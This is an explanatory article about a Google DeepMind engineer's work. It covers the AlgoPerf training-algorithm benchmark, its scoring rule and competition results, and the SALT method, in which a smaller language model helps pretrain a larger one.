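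Timing stops when the network reaches the target. Training curves often cross, so which algorithm is ahead depends on when they are compared. Measuring the time to a target avoids this problem. To set the targets, Dahl and colleagues ran four standard optimizers with 200 settings each on every workload. They repeated the best run 20 times and used the median result so that one lucky run would not set an unrealistic target.

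Entrants choose between two sets of tuning rules:

- **External tuning** allows several trials on each workload, with settings drawn from a range that the entrant specifies in advance. The fastest successful trial counts. The original design allowed 20 trials, and the first competition allowed five.
- **Self-tuning** allows no outside help. The algorithm must use the same settings everywhere or adjust them itself while the clock is running. The first competition gave these entries three times as long to finish.

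In both cases, the organizers repeat the process with different random seeds and take the median time. The entrant's search range counts as part of the algorithm because it can affect the results. Dahl and colleagues compared two ranges for AdamW. With 20 trials, the narrower range gave better results on all eight workloads, even though the wider one contained every setting in it. On one speech task, the error was 7.6% with the narrow range and 8.1% with the wide one.

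The final score depends on how close an entry comes to the fastest time on each workload. If r is the entry's time divided by the fastest time, the scoring rule works out as

score = average over workloads of (4 − r) / 3

with zero for any workload where r is above 4 or the entry misses the target. An entry that is fastest on one workload, takes 1.6 times as long as the winner on another and 2.5 times as long on a third, and fails on a fourth gets (1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.575. This favours algorithms that do reasonably well everywhere. Organizers also test entries on altered versions of the workloads, and an entry that fails on one of these can lose its credit for the original.

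### The first competition

The first competition attracted 18 entries from 10 teams. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), which Nado co-authored, analysed about 4,000 training runs. Distributed Shampoo won under external tuning, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, a well-tuned version of NAdamW, which is a relative of Adam. Like K-FAC, Shampoo is a preconditioner that accounts for relationships between weights, while Adam rescales each weight separately. Its win showed that an algorithm can finish training sooner even when each step requires more computation.

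The self-tuning winner was Schedule-Free AdamW, which averages the weights over time instead of lowering the learning rate on a schedule. It was about 8% faster than its baseline, which no other self-tuning entry beat. On the seven workloads that both completed, it was also about 10% faster than the external tuning baseline, which had five trials to find good settings.

The speed-up figures need careful interpretation because Kasimbeg and colleagues counted an algorithm that missed a target as if it had reached it just as time ran out. Entries missed the target in 21% of cases under external tuning and 37% under self-tuning. No entry reached every target, and only one trained ResNet-50 reliably. Shampoo won mainly because it was dependable. It was fastest on just two of the eight workloads, and on translation it took more than twice as long as the fastest entry.

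The organizers acknowledged that real problems are harder in one respect, since nobody supplies a reachable target and a sensible time limit in advance. The competition scored entries only on validation data, so it did not test how well the trained networks perform under dataset shift. It also compared particular programs, which may not show an algorithm at its best. Early in development, the same workload could run up to 60% slower in PyTorch than in JAX, the two software libraries that entrants could use. The organizers reduced most of these gaps to 12% or less.

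### The 2026 results and the question of scale

*Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reported a new round with 13 self-tuning entries, newer GPUs and a ninth workload, a small language model. Nado was not an author. An improved Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching the target on six of the nine workloads. It fixed a problem much like the one in Nado's 2020 paper on batch normalization. The old version collected its batch normalization statistics with one set of weights and made predictions with another, so the statistics did not match the weights used for prediction.

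The runner-up was officially AdEMAMix, a newer optimizer that adds a long-term memory of past gradients. But its entrants had set that memory to build up over 500,000 steps, and no workload ran nearly that long. In practice the entry was a well-tuned AdamW, and a version that did use the memory came twelfth.

The ranking in the new round also still depended on the tuning budget. The researchers tried 100 settings of four optimizers on every workload. With five trials or fewer, DiLoCo was the best choice because it rarely fails badly. With more trials, NAdamW and Muon, a newer preconditioned optimizer, did better. Muon was the fastest of the four when each workload used its own best setting, with an average speed score of 1.97 against 1.51 for NAdamW. When one setting was used for all nine workloads, NAdamW was slightly ahead, at 0.99 against 0.93.

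Critics often object that AlgoPerf's workloads are tiny compared with the training of leading AI models. The new language workload uses a dataset of 10 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and has a basic time limit of about nine hours on four GPUs. Meta said in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on more than 15 trillion tokens with over 16,000 GPUs. Gemini pretraining, which Nado works on now, is also far larger than the benchmark's workloads.

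This difference probably matters. Kasimbeg and colleagues cite a 2026 study of language models in which Muon did best in short runs but fell behind two other optimizers in longer ones. In the noisy quadratic model, preconditioning becomes more valuable as batches grow, so a test on four GPUs could underestimate its benefit. But a company cannot repeat its largest training run dozens of times to find the best settings, so an optimizer that works well with little tuning is especially useful. A high AlgoPerf score is a good reason to try an optimizer at a larger scale, but a developer would still need to test it at several increasing sizes before trusting it with an expensive run.

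## What does he do at Google DeepMind, and what has he said in public about AI?

Nado works on Gemini pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the model, in which it learns to predict text and other data. Google publishes little about how it pretrains Gemini. The publication closest to his current work is a 2024 paper on using a small language model to speed up the training of a larger one. He has made few known public remarks about AI, and they concern recruiting and comparisons between models.

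### From Google Brain to Gemini

In April 2023 Google combined Google Brain, until then part of Google Research, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. The rest of Google Research stayed separate. No public source gives a date for Nado's move, but by October 2024 he listed Google DeepMind as his affiliation on a paper where most of his co-authors listed Google Research.

Nado is a research engineer on Gemini pretraining, according to his X profile as of November 2026. His staff page lists work from 2024 but still places him at Google Brain, which no longer exists as a separate team.

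He is also an author of the first Gemini report, from 2023, and the Gemini 1.5 report, from 2024. Each report has hundreds of authors, so his authorship doesn't show what he worked on.

Google's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Gemini Large Scale Pretraining, DeepMind* (2026) gives a better idea of the work. The engineer responds to urgent problems in large training runs, improves the tools that the pretraining staff use, and helps researchers with the code, the model's design and the flow of data. The engineer also keeps the code orderly without making it hard for researchers to change. Nado's own duties may differ.

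Vlad Feinberg, Google DeepMind's pretraining area lead and a co-author of the 2024 paper, argued in an interview with The Peterman Post that research on language models is hard to separate from engineering. He said a new idea is only useful if someone can make it run efficiently. A Chinese account of the interview, CSDN's *40天不睡、5人死磕，DeepMind主管爆Gemini大战DeepSeek惨烈内幕*, reports that five people kept work on Gemini 2.0 going around the clock for 40 days, in shifts split between Silicon Valley and Paris. Chips could fail and data indexes could break at any time, wasting millions of dollars of computing.

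The Information attributed the strength of Gemini 3 to better pretraining. It also reported that many researchers expect such improvements to help models handle subjects outside their training data.

### How a weaker model can teach a stronger one

In ordinary pretraining, a language model reads a passage and predicts each next token. Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text supplies only one answer each time, so from "She poured the coffee into a mug" the model learns that "mug" was right, but not that "cup" would have been nearly as good.

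A second model can supply this missing information by giving a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are called soft labels, and learning from them is called distillation. Usually a small model learns from a large one. In *A Little Help Goes a Long Way*, Rawat, Sadhanala and colleagues (2024) had a large model learn from a small one, because developers often have a small model left over from an earlier generation or from early experiments. Nado was tenth of 15 authors and one of five who listed Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

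The large model, or student, learned from both the text and the teacher:

loss = (1 − ω) × (penalty against the actual token) + ω × (penalty against the teacher's probabilities)

The researchers set ω to 0.667, so the teacher had twice as much influence as the text. Suppose that in sentences like the one above, the next word is "mug" 60% of the time and "cup" 40%, while the teacher gives each word a probability of 50%. If a student sees one example ending in "mug", the text alone would train it to give "mug" a probability of 100%. Combining the text with the teacher's probabilities makes the target 67% for "mug" and 33% for "cup", which is much closer to the true frequencies.

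A weak teacher helps while the student knows little, but harms it once the student could do better without it. After thousands of examples, the text alone would lead the student to the correct 60% for "mug", but the teacher pulls the average target towards even odds, to only 53%.

Rawat and colleagues expressed this trade-off as a mathematical limit on the student's error. In simplified form,

error on new text ≤ training loss + sampling term + 4Mω × (teacher's average distance from the true probabilities)

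where M is the largest possible penalty for one token. The sampling term reflects the luck of which examples the student happens to see. A larger ω reduces it, because soft labels vary less than single words, but also increases the last term. If the teacher is accurate, the trade is worthwhile.

A small model is accurate on easy text and poor on hard text, so ideally it would teach only the easy parts. The researchers' method, SALT, approximates this by using the small model as a teacher only early in training, since neural networks tend to learn easy examples first.

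### What the experiment found

The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and the student 2.8 billion. The researchers trained every model for 208,000 steps on 545 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. SALT used the teacher for the first 36,000 steps. For comparison, the researchers trained one student with no teacher and another with the teacher throughout.

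They also tested using the small model to select difficult but learnable passages for the first stage. Each passage's score was its median penalty per token, so harder text scored higher. A token added nothing to the score if it was not among the small model's top ten predictions, since such tokens may be mostly noise. A list of random serial numbers, for example, is hard to predict but teaches a model almost nothing. The researchers computed the scores with an early copy of the small model, saved after 26,000 steps, and chose passages it had not yet been trained on, because familiar passages would have seemed easier than they were.

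The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly on text held back from training, and its average score on 28 standard language tasks.

| Model | Accuracy after 36,000 steps | Final accuracy | Final task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model (the teacher) | not given | 57.70% | 42.56 |
| Large model, no teacher | 56.68% | 58.99% | 47.32 |
| Large model, teacher throughout | 57.21% | 58.46% | 44.39 |
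| SALT | 57.21% | 59.10% | 47.94 |
| SALT with chosen text | 56.47% | 59.17% | 48.26 |

After 36,000 steps, the large model trained without a teacher was still less accurate than the finished small model, so it could still have learned from the small one. By the end of training it had overtaken the small model, and the large model that kept the small one as its teacher had fallen behind. The version trained on selected text started slowest, probably because its passages were harder, but finished with the highest accuracy.

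In a test on summarizing English news articles, the teacher's effect depended on how difficult the articles were. The researchers sorted them into easy, medium and hard by how well the small model handled them, and scored each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. After 36,000 training steps, the student trained with the teacher scored higher than a model trained without it on easy articles (6.76 to 6.15) but lower on hard ones (0.58 to 0.71). With SALT, the student caught up on hard articles after the teacher was removed, finishing at 0.99 to 0.97, and kept its lead on easy ones, at 9.68 to 8.80. When the teacher was used throughout training, the student finished behind on all three groups.

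After 36,000 steps, the taught student picked the right token more often than the student without a teacher, but its probabilities were worse. Its average penalty on held-out text was 2.160, compared with 2.011 for the other student. The researchers had rescaled the teacher's probabilities with a temperature, as in the calibration method that Nado helped to test in 2019, and the student had learned to match the rescaled probabilities rather than those of the text. Ordinary training in the second stage corrected this, and SALT finished with a slightly lower penalty, 1.863 against 1.868.

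### How much computing it saves

SALT passed the unassisted model's final task average after 146,000 steps, about 70% of the full run. Steps with a teacher take longer, because the small model has to make its own predictions. Rawat and colleagues estimated the extra cost at one-eighth of a step, and measured a slowdown of 12%. The total cost was therefore about

146,000 + 36,000 / 8 = 150,500 ordinary steps

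which is 28% less than 208,000.

This calculation leaves out the computing needed to train the small model. The researchers estimate that the small model needs about half as much computing per prediction as the large one. If the same holds for training, its 208,000 steps would take about as much computing as 104,000 steps of the large model. That would bring the total to the equivalent of roughly 254,500 large-model steps, more than training the large model alone. Rawat and colleagues suggested that a small model could be worth training just to help a larger one, but in this experiment that would have used more computing than it saved. The method saves computing if the small model already exists, or if it can help train several large ones.

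The improvement in quality also depends heavily on LAMBADA, a task in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. SALT raised the LAMBADA score from 36.2 to 48.3, which accounts for about 70% of its total gain across the 28 tasks. Without LAMBADA, the final averages are 47.93 for SALT and 47.74 for the model with no teacher. The main results give a single score for each model, so such a small difference could be ordinary variation between runs. The claim about speed depends less on LAMBADA, because on the other 27 tasks SALT had already matched the model with no teacher after 146,000 steps.

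Differences were larger after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a particular task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model with no teacher solved 31.8%, SALT 34.9% and the version with chosen text 35.3%. On the first part of ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another, the scores were 63.7%, 67.0% and 67.3%. Gains in summarizing were much smaller. The comparison may have put SALT at a disadvantage, since the researchers had chosen the fine-tuning settings for the model with no teacher and reused them for the others. In papers on new optimizers, Nado and his colleagues had found uneven tuning that favored the new methods.

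Rawat and colleagues write that Qin and colleagues had already distilled from a smaller language model early in training, in 2022. They say they added larger models, more data, a wider set of tests and a mathematical explanation. A second version of the abstract on Nado's staff page also reports improvements for a model with 8.6 billion parameters.

Later researchers have tried to get more from smaller teachers. *Late-to-Early Training* (2026) uses a small pretrained model's internal representations, rather than its predictions, to guide the early layers of a larger model at the start of training. With a teacher a tenth of the student's size, the method trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model up to 1.6 times faster. A teacher that small would take much less compute to train, which weakens the objection about hidden compute.

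Google has not disclosed whether it has used SALT for Gemini. The problem SALT addresses is still open for the Gemini team. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, the heads of the project named learning efficiently from data as an area where models still disappoint.

### Public statements about AI

In autumn 2026 Nado was publicly recruiting for Gemini pretraining. Google had advertised its research engineer post, in London or Mountain View, California, on 30 July, but it is unclear whether he was recruiting for this post. It required a degree in computer science or equivalent experience, two years of work with Python machine learning libraries (an internship or open-source contributions also counted) and one year of machine learning. It did not require a doctorate or published papers.

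Nado has also commented on comparisons between AI models and on leaderboards, which rank models by test scores or users' votes. His most detailed public advice on machine learning is still the *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook*. He has made no known public statements about AI risk, alignment or regulation.
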